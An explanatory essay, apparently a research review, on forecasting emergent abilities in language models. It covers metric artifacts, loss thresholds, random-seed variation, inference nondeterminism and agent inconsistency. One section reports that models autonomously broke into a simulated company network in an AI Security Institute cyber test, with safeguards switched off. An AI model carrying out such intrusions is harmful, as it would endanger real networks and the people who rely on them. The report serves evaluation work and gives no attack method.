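| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.001 | 10.0 bits |
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 0.11 | 3.2 bits |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.35 | 1.5 bits |
| 0.97 | 0.3 | 0.74 | 0.4 bits |

Across the last three rows, accuracy per token rises by only 17 percentage points, but exact match rises by 63. The first row shows a second problem. A model that gets half of the tokens right produces a perfect answer about once in a thousand attempts, so it has a 91% chance of scoring zero on a test with 100 questions. A researcher who saw that score would conclude that the model can't do the task. Schaeffer and colleagues also attribute apparent jumps to researchers testing too few large models to see the shape of the curve.

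They tested this explanation in three ways. In the first, GPT-3 models of several sizes multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. With exact scoring, the ability to produce four- or five-digit answers seemed to appear suddenly. They then scored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens to add, delete or replace to correct an answer, and the improvement across model sizes became much smoother. They also generated more test questions, which showed that even the smaller models did better than chance under exact scoring.

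The second test looked at published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. If a model really gains an ability suddenly, most reasonable metrics should show it. But at most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed possible jumps. In a separate list that Wei had compiled by hand, over 92% of the emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics. One was exact match, and the other gave a multiple-choice answer full credit if the model assigned the correct option the highest probability and no credit otherwise. Apparent jumps by Google's LaMDA models also disappeared when the researchers rescored the tasks with the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities.

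In the third test, the researchers deliberately created jumps in networks that process images, where they knew of no earlier reports of sudden abilities. One set of networks compressed photographs and rebuilt them, and the error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers counted only the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability to rebuild images seemed to appear abruptly. They got a similar result with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network classified several in a row correctly.

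There is also a risk of finding jumps by chance. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 families of models, BIG-Bench offers a huge number of places to look for one. (The paper puts the total at around a million combinations, though its own figures multiply to about 88,000.)

These results support the observer view, since the researchers made jumps disappear without changing any answers. Still, exact match is a legitimate measure. A total with one wrong digit is useless to someone who uses a language model to add up invoices, so for that person the rise from 8% to 80% was a real and rather sudden change. Schaeffer and colleagues don't deny this. They say their paper shows only that some claimed emergent abilities seem to be mirages, not that language models can't have any.

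The argument also assumes that per-token accuracy on a particular task improves smoothly, which scaling laws for average error don't establish. If per-token accuracy on three-digit sums also jumped, changing the metric would not remove the jump.

### Objections to the mirage argument

Berti and colleagues think the mirage paper claims too much. Their best example is the sum 4237 + 5487 = 9724. A model that answers 2724 is off by 7,000, but only one digit needs correcting, so by edit distance the answer is nearly right. They conclude that edit distance measures how similar two strings of digits look and may be a poor measure of arithmetic.

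Edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic, but it could still be useful for forecasting. If it improves steadily while exact accuracy is still near zero, and exact accuracy reliably rises later, then it gives advance warning of that rise.

Berti and colleagues also object to the logarithmic scale that Schaeffer and colleagues use to show that accuracy improves smoothly. On that scale, a rise from 1% to 10% takes up as much room as a rise from 10% to 100%, and Berti and colleagues ask whether the second rise isn't a significant jump. It is, on any scale, but the choice of scale matters for predicting it, because a curve that looks flat and then vertical on one scale may be easy to extrapolate on another.

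Their third objection concerns the "emergence score" that the BIG-Bench analysis used. This divides the difference between a family's best and worst results by a typical step between neighboring sizes:

emergence score = (highest − lowest) / √(median of the squared steps)

The emergence score is negative if the best result comes from a smaller model than the worst. Berti and colleagues say the mirage paper counted only scores above 100 as emergent, and they suggest that scores between 20 and 100 might also qualify. Their example is four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The steps are 5, 10 and 70 points, so the emergence score is the 85-point range divided by the median step of 10, or 8.5. Most people would call the last step a jump, but cutoffs of 100 and 20 would both miss it. The example is therefore evidence against using this score at all when a family has only a few models.

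The most direct evidence against the measurement explanation would be a jump that appears under a metric with partial credit. Berti and colleagues report that Wei's team found several such jumps, in modular arithmetic, phonetic transcription, translation between French and English, and a task about the periodic table. Jacob Steinhardt also found a sudden improvement in French-to-English translation as measured by BLEU, a standard score that compares a translation with a reference text.

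The translation example is weaker evidence of a real jump than it seems. BLEU gives partial credit, but it multiplies its scores for matches of one, two, three and four words in a row, so a translation with no four-word match scores zero. Schaeffer and colleagues ran simulations in which small changes in accuracy per token caused steep changes in BLEU. A metric can therefore have many possible values and still behave much like exact match. This doesn't explain the other examples, some of which may be real jumps.

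### Thresholds in training loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by training loss instead of size. A small model trained on a lot of text can reach the same loss as a larger one trained on less, so size alone is a poor guide to how much a model has learned. The researchers trained more than 30 models from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, ranging from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, and tested them on 12 benchmarks.

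Models with the same loss did about equally well on a benchmark, whatever their size. On eight benchmarks, results improved steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of math word problems, models did no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then they started to improve. The threshold was about the same for all four, which is surprising given how much the tasks differ.

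To check whether scoring had caused this, the researchers looked at MMLU and C-Eval again with two continuous metrics. One was the probability that the model gave to the correct option, which also started to rise only when the loss fell below the threshold. The other was the Brier score, where lower is better. It did improve earlier, but Du and colleagues argue that this improvement was empty. Someone who knows nothing and gives each of four options a 25% chance gets a Brier score of

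0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

Before the threshold, the models' Brier scores were no better than this. The models were becoming less confident in wrong answers without learning which were right.

This is good evidence that exact scoring did not create the threshold, at least on those two exams. The researchers did not repeat the check on the math problems. Those require a complete numerical answer, so if the mirage argument is right, a jump should appear there. A model might also learn some of the relevant facts before it can express them by choosing among four options, and all three metrics would miss that early progress.

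Berti and colleagues describe the improvement after the threshold as abrupt, but Du and colleagues write that performance "gradually climbs". The curve bends where improvement begins, but it does not leap from failure to success. The change is less dramatic than GPT-3's jump in addition, but it is still hard to forecast, because nothing in a flat line at 25% shows that it is about to rise.

Berti and colleagues describe another result that also appears under a continuous metric. Gu and colleagues (2025) trained models on web pages mixed with a small share of invented biographies. Below a critical share, a model learned almost none of the biographical facts, even after seeing each one thousands of times. Above that share, it learned them. A similar transition occurred as models grew, and both transitions appeared in the models' loss on test data. One explanation is that a model's limited capacity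 is better used on common patterns until the biographies are frequent enough, or the model is large enough, to make storing them worthwhile.

These thresholds count against the strong form of the observer view, in which jumps exist only in the scoring. They don't show that the abilities were unpredictable, because an abrupt change can still be predicted. Water freezes abruptly at 0°C, for example, but anyone tracking its temperature can anticipate the change.

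### Whether anyone could have extrapolated the curve

People in this dispute often treat whether a curve is smooth and whether anyone could have extrapolated it beforehand as one question, but the two have separate answers. GPT-3's results on addition show how much the second answer can depend on the forecaster. Suppose a forecaster has tested models with 6 billion and 13 billion parameters and wants to predict the accuracy of one with 175 billion. The 13-billion model got 8% right. The published figure for models smaller than that is only "under 1%", so suppose the 6-billion model got exactly 0.5%.

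One forecaster plots accuracy against the logarithm of size and draws a straight line. Accuracy rose by 7.5 points over slightly more than one doubling in size, and there are 3.75 doublings left to go, so the forecast is 33%. Another forecaster uses the equations behind the mirage argument. If exact match is e^(−n × loss) and the loss follows a power law, then minus the logarithm of accuracy also follows a power law, for answers of any length:

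−ln(accuracy) = n × (N/c)^α

The negative natural log of accuracy is 5.30 for the smaller model and 2.53 for the larger one. Extending this trend to 175 billion parameters gives 0.21, or 81% accuracy. The actual model of that size scored 80%.

Both forecasters had the same two numbers. If the true accuracy is 80%, the forecast of 33% adds about 0.67 bits of surprisal per question, while the forecast of 81% adds almost none. So most of the apparent jump could have been avoidable surprise, as the observer view would suggest.

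But this calculation overstates how well the second forecaster could have done. In 2020 nobody had a strong reason to prefer that equation, and it is easy to pick a good one after seeing the answer. The forecast also depends on the smaller model's exact accuracy. If that accuracy was 0.1% instead of 0.5%, the forecast becomes 92%, and if it was 0.9%, it becomes 73%. To tell 0.1% from 0.9%, the forecaster would need about a thousand test questions, since the model would get roughly one right in the first case and nine in the second. With only 50 questions, the forecaster would probably see no correct answers in either case and have nothing to extrapolate from.

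As the relational view predicts, the same rise can be foreseeable with a thousand questions and the right equation, but unforeseeable with 50 questions or the wrong equation. A forecaster can also measure more finely by using more computing power, for example by running a model on the same question repeatedly until it succeeds. If one model needs about 1,000 attempts and the next needs about 100, the forecaster can see a tenfold improvement that one attempt per question would almost certainly have missed. Berti and colleagues list PassUntil, which comes from Hu and colleagues' work on what they call infinite-resolution evaluation, among the current ways to predict emergent abilities.

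Other current methods go through the loss. A developer first uses a scaling law to predict the loss of a planned model, then uses results from existing models to convert that loss into a score on a benchmark. Du and colleagues show how this works for an ability with a threshold. With a fixed amount of training text, the loss of a model with N parameters is

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

L∞ is the loss that would remain however large the model became, and N₀ and α, which is positive here, are constants fitted to data. If the ability begins when the loss reaches a threshold η, the smallest model that has it should have

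N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

To see how precise such a forecast might be, suppose that L∞ = 1.7, N₀ = 300 million and α = 0.3, which are invented but fairly realistic values. With a threshold of 2.2, the ability should appear at about 3 billion parameters. If the threshold is really 2.1, it appears at about 6.4 billion. An error of only 0.1 in the threshold more than doubles the predicted size because the loss falls so slowly as models grow.

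The larger problem is finding the threshold. Someone has to train at least one model past it, since all the models before it score at chance. After that, the method can predict which later models will have the ability. Du and colleagues' results make the threshold easier to find, because the first model past it doesn't have to be very large. Their models with up to 6 billion parameters scored near chance on the four hard benchmarks after training on at most 500 billion tokens, but longer training can lower a model's loss without making it larger. A developer could train a smaller model for longer and look for new abilities before paying to train a large one.

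Predicting ability from loss can also fail. Du and colleagues warn that losses aren't directly comparable between models that train on different text or tokenize it differently. Berti and colleagues cite work by Elhady and colleagues (2025) in which two models predicted text equally well but differed dramatically in their emergent abilities after the kind of text changed.

Performance can change smoothly as models grow and still be hard to predict. Sun and Wang (2025), whose study Berti and colleagues summarize, analyzed 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones. They found no sudden jump on any of the 12. The performance curves were continuous but wavy or U-shaped, and gains became unpredictable beyond about 7 billion parameters on the easier benchmarks and 84 billion on the harder ones. Scores declined on three of the harder benchmarks.

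But that study can't rule out jumps in individual model families. If each family gains an ability suddenly but at a different size, the average over thousands of models will rise gradually. A similar problem arises within one family, because models that differ only in their random seed can fall on either side of a jump.

### A simulated network beaten on its first use

These problems also arise outside benchmarks of arithmetic and exam questions, as a recent test of hacking ability shows. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes Zero Energy, the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network that an AI system has to break into without human help. The institute planted a route for the system to find in its easier ranges but not in Zero Energy, which also followed many standard defensive practices.

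OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every attempt at the institute's cyber range. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute had spent five months building the range, and that its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that they had expected it to hold "for a lot longer".

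On a graph of success by model, this is a jump from 0% to 100%. But the graph has only three points, and the range was new, so there were no earlier failed attacks to extrapolate from. The result for GPT-5.6 Sol also reflects the test conditions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that, according to the institute, GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. A pass rate of zero also doesn't show whether a run failed at the first obstacle or the last.

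A pass rate can also hide progress at the top of the scale. Both Astra models have a perfect record, but Constantin gives a median time of 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra's successes and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra's. If the institute had stopped every run after 24 hours, GPT-6 Astra would have failed more than half of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra would have succeeded in more than half. The jump would then have looked more gradual, spread over three models instead of two, even though the models were the same.

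Part of the surprise may also come from a setup mistake. Thesis9 explains that a misconfiguration gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute intended, roughly as if an attacker already had a foothold. The models therefore took an easier test than the one the designers had based their expectations on. The institute had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and no security team was watching the network.

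Other tests measured partial progress, so it is possible to check whether their results had given any warning. The AI Security Institute's earlier range, The Last Ones, is a simulated attack with 32 steps. The institute reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the whole attack.

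The average number of steps is more informative than a pass rate, but it is hard to convert into one. Suppose that all 32 steps are equally difficult and an attack ends at the first failure. A model that completes 16 steps on average would then succeed at about 95% of individual steps and finish the whole attack about 22% of the time. One that completes 22 steps would succeed at almost 98% of individual steps and finish 46% of the time. By this calculation, Opus 4.6 should have finished about two of its ten full-length runs, but it finished none. That could be bad luck, since the same calculation gives about a 9% chance of finishing none. Or some of the later steps may be much harder than the earlier ones, so that a model can make steady progress and then get stuck.

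After April, a later version of Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. In 3 of 10 attempts, it also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had solved before. The AI Security Institute pointed out that this improvement came without a new model release. An evaluator who had followed these results should have expected models to solve harder ranges fairly soon.

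However, the results for OpenAI's own models gave little warning before GPT-6 Astra arrived. The security company Irregular, in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, found that GPT-5.6 Sol was only slightly better at offensive hacking than GPT-5.5. Anyone who extrapolated from that step would have expected another small one. The next step was large, as the scores in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* show:

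| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Finding weaknesses in real systems, easy | 14% | 63% |
| Finding weaknesses in real systems, medium | 15% | 30% |
| Finding weaknesses in real systems, hard | 17% | 39% |
| Finding weaknesses in real systems, elite | 0% | 0% |
| Complete attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |

These figures were public by September. Mathrubhumi reports that OpenAI also gave GPT-6 Astra its highest cybersecurity risk rating, "Critical", on 3 September. One criterion for that rating is the ability to devise and carry out a new attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal, which nearly describes Zero Energy.

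So the answer depends on when someone made the forecast. In July, measures of partial progress showed that hacking ability was rising quickly across the industry, but not that OpenAI's next model would be so much better than its last. By September, they showed that the change had already happened. An evaluator who still gave GPT-6 Astra only a small chance of beating Zero Energy could have avoided much of the surprise. But no one could have predicted a 100% success rate from those figures, since the model failed most of the hard challenges and all of the elite ones.

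A reasonable forecaster might have been unsure whether the model could beat the range nearly every time or hardly ever. If the forecaster gave those two possibilities even odds, the whole series of 11 successes would carry about one bit of surprisal, nearly all of it from the first run. For someone who instead gave each run an independent 50% chance of success, the same series would carry 11 bits. A perfect record is therefore much more surprising to an observer who treats the runs as unrelated, even though most of the uncertainty was about whether the model was good enough, a single fact that affected every run.

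General trends in hacking ability did not settle that fact in advance either. In an earlier assessment quoted in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the institute said that the length of hacking tasks AI can complete was doubling within months, but that this evidence did not show when AI would reach specific thresholds or how it would perform against defended networks. The news site gentic.news reports that the institute shortened its estimate of the doubling time from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Thesis9 reports that the institute has repeatedly revised its forecasts upward this year. A single upward revision may just be a response to new information, but a long run of them suggests that the forecasts were too cautious, because forecasters who had used all their evidence should not be able to guess the direction of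 their next correction.

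## Whether chance in training puts some behavior beyond forecasting

Forecasts of a larger model's abilities usually assume that a training recipe always produces the same system. Developers rarely test this because they tend to train a large model only once. If they trained it again with the same size, data and settings but a different random seed, the second system might lack an ability the first one had. Even a forecaster who understood the recipe perfectly could therefore be wrong about the system a particular run produces.

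### One recipe, two kinds of result

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the type of network used in most language models, from hundreds of random seeds at each size. In one experiment, they trained 200 models per size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results fell into two groups. Some runs had learned a method that also worked on longer numbers, while others mostly failed.

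Averages are misleading when results split like this. Suppose 70 of 100 seeds score 95% and the other 30 score 5%. The average is 68%, but a forecaster who predicted 68% would be wrong about every run by at least 27 points. A better forecast would give each run a 70% chance of scoring 95% and a 30% chance of scoring 5%, which still leaves 0.88 bits of expected surprisal.

The split can also make an ability seem to jump at a particular size when only its probability is rising. Suppose the chance of success is 20% for a small model, 50% for a medium one and 80% for a large one, and a researcher trains one model of each size. In 32% of such experiments, the small model will fail and the other two will succeed. In another 32%, only the large model will succeed. In 20%, a larger model will fail where a smaller one succeeded. Zhao and colleagues found similar variation on a counting task, where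 performance across sizes showed a sudden jump with one seed and a nearly straight line with another.

The addition models still fell into two groups when Zhao and colleagues scored them by their largest error on any single token, a continuous measure, so exact scoring doesn't explain the split. They also found that training loss across 80 seeds of a language model had a smooth distribution with a single peak. A developer who watched only the loss would have thought the runs were nearly interchangeable.

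The evidence from larger models is weaker. Zhao and colleagues took a language model with 500 million parameters, reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values, and continued training on mixtures of news and MMLU exam questions, with 80 runs per mixture. With 10% exam questions, one group of runs scored near zero and the other scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. With more than 20%, every run scored around 25% or better. But most of each network was the same in every run. The split also depended mainly on whether a model had learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, which is a smaller difference than whether it knew the material.

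Some outcomes in these experiments were the same for every seed. Addition models with only one layer never managed the longer sums, however wide they were, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters always learned the exam format at the 10% mixture. The seed mattered most at sizes in between, where a network could learn the task but often didn't.

### Abilities that appear at random times

A run that fails may have needed more training time. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied when abilities appear in Pythia, a public family of language models whose developers saved copies throughout training. They compared five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each.

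One task was to complete a repeated string of digits. Baherwani and colleagues dated the ability to the first copy saved during training in which the model's most likely next token was the right one. The probability of the right token stayed very low for a long time, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. When this happened varied widely among models of the same size trained with different seeds. Larger models learned the task earlier on average. All ten seeds succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, while some smaller models never did.

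To find out what had changed, the researchers looked at attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine which earlier tokens influence the current one. Each head has an attention pattern, a set of weights over those tokens. The experiment went as follows:

1. They took the first saved copy with the ability and the copy just before it, and gave both the same text.
2. In the earlier copy, they replaced one head's attention pattern with the pattern from the later copy and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.
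3. They repeated this for every head and picked the 16 with the largest effect.
4. They replaced the patterns of those heads together, leaving the rest of the earlier copy alone.

The last step recovered most of the missing performance. Two of the heads had previously spread their attention almost evenly. Now one attended to the previous token, and the other found the earlier passage to copy from. The other components needed for the task were apparently already in place.

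This is good evidence about what the models were missing, although the researchers chose the heads by their effect on the same example they then tested. It doesn't explain why one seed found the patterns sooner than another. An experiment with an artificial task offers a partial explanation. The network had to learn which few of 16 input digits determined each output digit. With eight relevant digits, it made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, but when the researchers nudged its attention toward the right digits, it learned the task in under 1,000. Most of the delay therefore came from finding the relevant digits. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches separately, so a model with more heads has more chances to find the pattern.

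If the search had no memory, success would be like the decay of a radioactive atom. A long wait would not be a sign that it was near, and nobody could forecast its timing. But if the search leaves traces before it succeeds, someone might be able to measure them.

### A forecast for each seed

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, found such a trace for induction, the ability to continue a sequence by finding where it occurred earlier. Given "A B" and later "A" again, a model with induction predicts "B". The trace is the formation of a head in the first layer that attends to the previous token, which happens before the ability appears. This head helps with induction because it gives the model a record of which token followed which.

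Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers, differing only in random seed, on an artificial language in which some passages repeated. Howe also trained 15 models that couldn't develop induction. Ten of these saw a version of the language with no repetition, and five had only one layer. False alarms can't be measured without such models, because a rule that predicted induction in every run would make no errors on the other 30.

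The models gained induction between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The precursor appeared a median of 975 steps earlier, and the runs developed it in almost exactly the order in which they later gained induction (rank correlation 0.977, where 1 is a perfect match). No alarm occurred in any of the blocked runs. A rule based on training loss ranked the runs equally well, but its median warning was only 50 steps, so it mostly detected the change as it happened.

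Howe used half of the 30 runs to set a forecast window 300 steps wide, and the other 15 all gained the ability inside it. If every time in the observed range was equally likely beforehand, narrowing the range from 1,750 steps to 300 removes about 2.5 bits of surprisal per run. That is a real gain, but the timing didn't vary much to begin with. A forecaster who ignored the seed and always predicted step 6,525 would never have been off by more than 875 steps.

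The forecasts also worked on new configurations. Howe fixed the rule in advance and tested it on a wider model with less repetition in its training data, where all 10 runs fell inside the window, and then on a different artificial language, where 9 of 10 did.

Howe then designed a language to break the rule. In this language the previous token was useful even without repetition, so the precursor could form even in models that could never develop induction. The simple rule gave a false alarm in all 10 blocked runs. Waiting until the model also showed early signs of copying eliminated the false alarms. The combined rule also ranked the ten successful runs perfectly and gave a median warning of 1,900 steps. A precursor is therefore informative only if the forecaster knows why it forms, and that reason can change with the training data.

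Finally, Howe found that the gap between precursor and ability depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Halving the rate more than doubled the gap, so a fixed number of steps could not be a general rule. Across 80 runs, including the successful ones in the new language, the alarm tended to come after about 84% of the steps needed for the ability to appear. Howe therefore replaced the fixed gap with a proportional one and tested it at another learning rate, where all five runs fell inside the new window. That test was easier to pass because the window is wide. After an alarm at step 5,000, the proportional rule allows the ability to appear anywhere from step 5,550 to step 6,800.

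Howe and Baherwani's team can both be right about how random the timing is, though their results seem to conflict. Howe found that public Pythia models of different sizes all gained induction between the same two saved copies. But Howe measured copying of random sequences, which appears early, and the saved copies are too far apart to show small differences in timing. Baherwani and colleagues found wide variation in when a model first got a particular example right, which can happen much later. They note that this time also differs between examples of the same task.

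Neither result shows that anyone can forecast the abilities developers worry about most. Howe studied one ability in very small models, and Baherwani and colleagues tested no model above a billion parameters. Most dangerous abilities have no known precursor, and a company training its largest model has only one run, with no blocked runs for comparison.

### Chance and ignorance

People who study risk often divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance in the process itself and would remain however much an observer learned. On the usual view of physics, the timing of a radioactive decay is uncertain in this way. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the observer doesn't know, and more information can reduce it. For example, turning over a face-down card removes the uncertainty about which card it is.

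By this test, uncertainty about how behavior will differ between seeds reflects the observer's ignorance, because the developer chooses the seed and the rest of the training run is arithmetic. Jaynes would have called it a mistake to describe such a run as random in itself.

But knowing the seed hardly helps before training, because nothing about the number 93 indicates whether that run will learn to count. Unless someone finds a shortcut, the only way to find out is to carry out the training. Until then, a forecaster can do no better than use the success rate of other seeds, as with dice. If that rate is 70% and the run fails, the forecaster has 1.74 bits of surprisal and could not have avoided any of it.

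Whether differences between seeds count as chance or ignorance therefore depends on how much training and measurement a forecaster can do. In Howe's experiment, someone who knew only the recipe could narrow the ability's appearance to a range of 1,750 steps. Someone who had run about five-sixths of the training up to that point, and had measured the right head, could narrow it to 300. Someone who had already completed an identical run could predict the exact step. The seed was the same in all three cases. Partial training costs less than a full run but can still be expensive, so for a developer deciding whether to start an expensive run, the difference between seeds still works like chance. Small trial runs might show how likely each outcome is, but not which one the full run will produce.

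Even an exact repeat of a training run may give different results. Computers round numbers, so the order of addition can matter. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, adding 0.1 to a one followed by twenty zeros and then subtracting the large number gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. During training, the order can depend on which part of a chip finishes first. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) explains that two runs with the same configuration produce meaningfully different models even if they differ only in such tiny effects.

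Engineers can remove most of this randomness. The Chinese company DeepSeek, in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes software that makes training reproducible down to the last bit. But such guarantees tend to be narrow. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, the guarantee of identical results in PyTorch, a widely used software package, applies only within one release on one platform. A developer who wants the seed to determine the outcome also has to keep the machine and the software version the same.

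### Finished systems that give different answers

Variation in a finished system can also be random to one observer and predictable to another. Users often set a language model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words, to zero so that it always picks the most likely word. The same prompt should then get the same answer every time, but it often doesn't. Thinking Machines Lab traced most of this variation to how many other people are using the service. That number affects how many requests the server processes together, which changes the order in which it adds numbers and therefore how the results are rounded. Someone who knew all the requests on the server could predict the answer exactly, but each user sees only their own request, so the variation is effectively random to them.

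A summary on OpenAI's forum, also called *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, reports that 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different answers with standard software and one answer after the fix. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls this variation a "tractable engineering problem" rather than a fundamental limit. It reports that the fix initially reduced processing speed by about 61.5%, and that another team later cut the loss to about 34%. So a company may leave this uncertainty in place because removing it slows processing.

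Small differences matter more for agents, because each action affects the next. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at software tasks. An agent's overall score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which attempt at each task they counted, and it still varied at temperature zero. Attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text and went on to try different solutions. Scores on individual tasks can vary far more than the average. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of office work, one system scored 0.80 on an expense claim and 0.10 on a later attempt at it.

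Newer agents are also inconsistent. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) had five agents attempt each of 50 professional tasks five times. Depending on the agent, the five attempts did not all get the same result (pass, partial or fail) on 18% to 46% of the tasks. On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, the range was 27% to 42%. Of Claude Fable 5.1's 43 recorded passes on Terminal-Bench, 21 were on tasks it failed in at least one of its five attempts.

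Much of this behavior is still predictable. In a larger set of 87 tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.6, about 78% of the variation in scores came from differences between tasks, and only 22% from differences between attempts at the same task. On the typical task, scores hardly varied between attempts. Of the 24 tasks the agent passed at least once, it passed 12 every time. A forecaster who knows which tasks an agent always passes or always fails can therefore predict most results and be uncertain only about the rest.

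Five attempts aren't always enough to tell which tasks are stable. If an agent succeeds at a task 90% of the time, it has a 59% chance of passing five times in a row and looking reliable. Sediqin and colleagues repeated 50 of the 87 tasks. Based on the first set of results, they would have expected about 13 to vary, but 23 did. An evaluator who relied on the first set would have been too confident, and could have avoided some of the surprise by testing more.

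Greater ability has not made agents much more consistent. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task in two benchmarks. They scored consistency on a task with success rate p as (2p − 1)², which is 1 for an agent that always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 for one that succeeds 80% of the time, and 0 for one that succeeds half the time. Consistency was low across all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task, so their approach varies more between runs.

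### Longer reasoning and inconsistent errors

Many current systems write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer or act. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether this makes their mistakes less consistent. They split a system's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a system's error that stays the same when it tries again, such as always choosing the same wrong answer, and variance is the part that changes between attempts. The researchers defined "error-incoherence" as the share of the error that comes from variance. An observer who has seen a consistent mistake can expect it again, but even a well-informed observer can't predict which inconsistent mistake will come next.

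The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, all from 2025, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. Errors were less consistent on questions that took more reasoning. Those questions were also harder, so the researchers compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than the median had less consistent errors than shorter attempts, though both groups were about equally accurate.

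The blog post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that this comparison still doesn't separate the effect of the models from the effect of the questions. Perhaps a short argument can support only one or two of the options, while a long one can support any of them. Longer reasoning would then lead to more varied answers because of the questions, whichever system answered them. This seems a fair objection to the causal claim, but a forecaster could still use the correlation, because a long chain of reasoning would suggest that another attempt might give a different answer.

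RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects to the measure itself. Error-incoherence is the share of a system's error that comes from variance, so it can be high in a system that is almost never wrong. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.12 and a variance of 0.08, so variance makes up 40% of its error. A larger model has a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.04, so variance makes up 80%. The larger model counts as twice as incoherent, although it has half the variance. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that a system can have lower error and higher error-incoherence. The measure helps describe the errors that remain, but an observer who wants to know how often a system will surprise them needs the total variance.

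Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. Giving a model a larger reasoning budget improved its accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in most cases, so the effect of having a model reason longer differs from the pattern seen when it happens to reason longer. Rabanser and colleagues likewise found that reasoning models were generally more reliable than others, though they measured reliability more broadly.

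Averaging several answers worked better. With o4-mini, variance fell roughly in proportion to the number of answers averaged, as statistical theory predicts, while bias stayed the same. Someone who needs a predictable answer to an exam question can get one by using more computation to average more answers. Averaging is much harder for an agent that acts in the world, because it can't average actions such as sending an email.

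## What the search for novel and surprising behavior shows

Developers usually want an AI system to behave as they expect, but some researchers have written programs that search for new or unexpected behavior. They had to turn novelty and surprise into scores that a computer can calculate, so anyone can check what those scores depend on.

### Objectives that lead away from the goal

Most of these programs use evolutionary search, which imitates breeding. A search starts with a population of random candidates, such as small neural networks that steer a simulated robot. It tests and scores each candidate, copies the best ones with small random changes, and repeats the process with the copies. The scoring rule, called a fitness function, normally measures how close a candidate came to the researcher's objective.

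Pursuing an objective directly can make it harder to reach. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, give the example of a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when a person pulls their fingers apart. To get free, the person first has to push their fingers together, which looks like a step in the wrong direction. An objective is called deceptive if it rewards steps that lead to a dead end.

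Their first experiments used a simulated robot in a maze. The robot had sensors for nearby walls and for the direction of the goal. Its fitness depended on its straight-line distance from the goal when it finished, ignoring walls. In the harder of two mazes, a dead end came close to the goal, while the correct route passed through places much farther away. Robots that drove into the dead end got high scores, and the program discarded robots that had set off the right way. The search based on distance solved the maze in only 3 of 40 runs. A search that assigned fitness at random solved it in 4.

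### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley's alternative, novelty search, ignores the objective and rewards candidates for behaving differently from the others:

1. Describe each candidate's behavior by a few numbers. In the maze, these are the coordinates of the place where the robot finished.
2. Measure how far this is from the behavior of every other candidate in the current population, and from an archive of earlier candidates that were unusual in their time.
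3. Average the distances to the k nearest neighbors. This is the candidate's novelty.
4. Add the candidate to the archive if its novelty is above a threshold.
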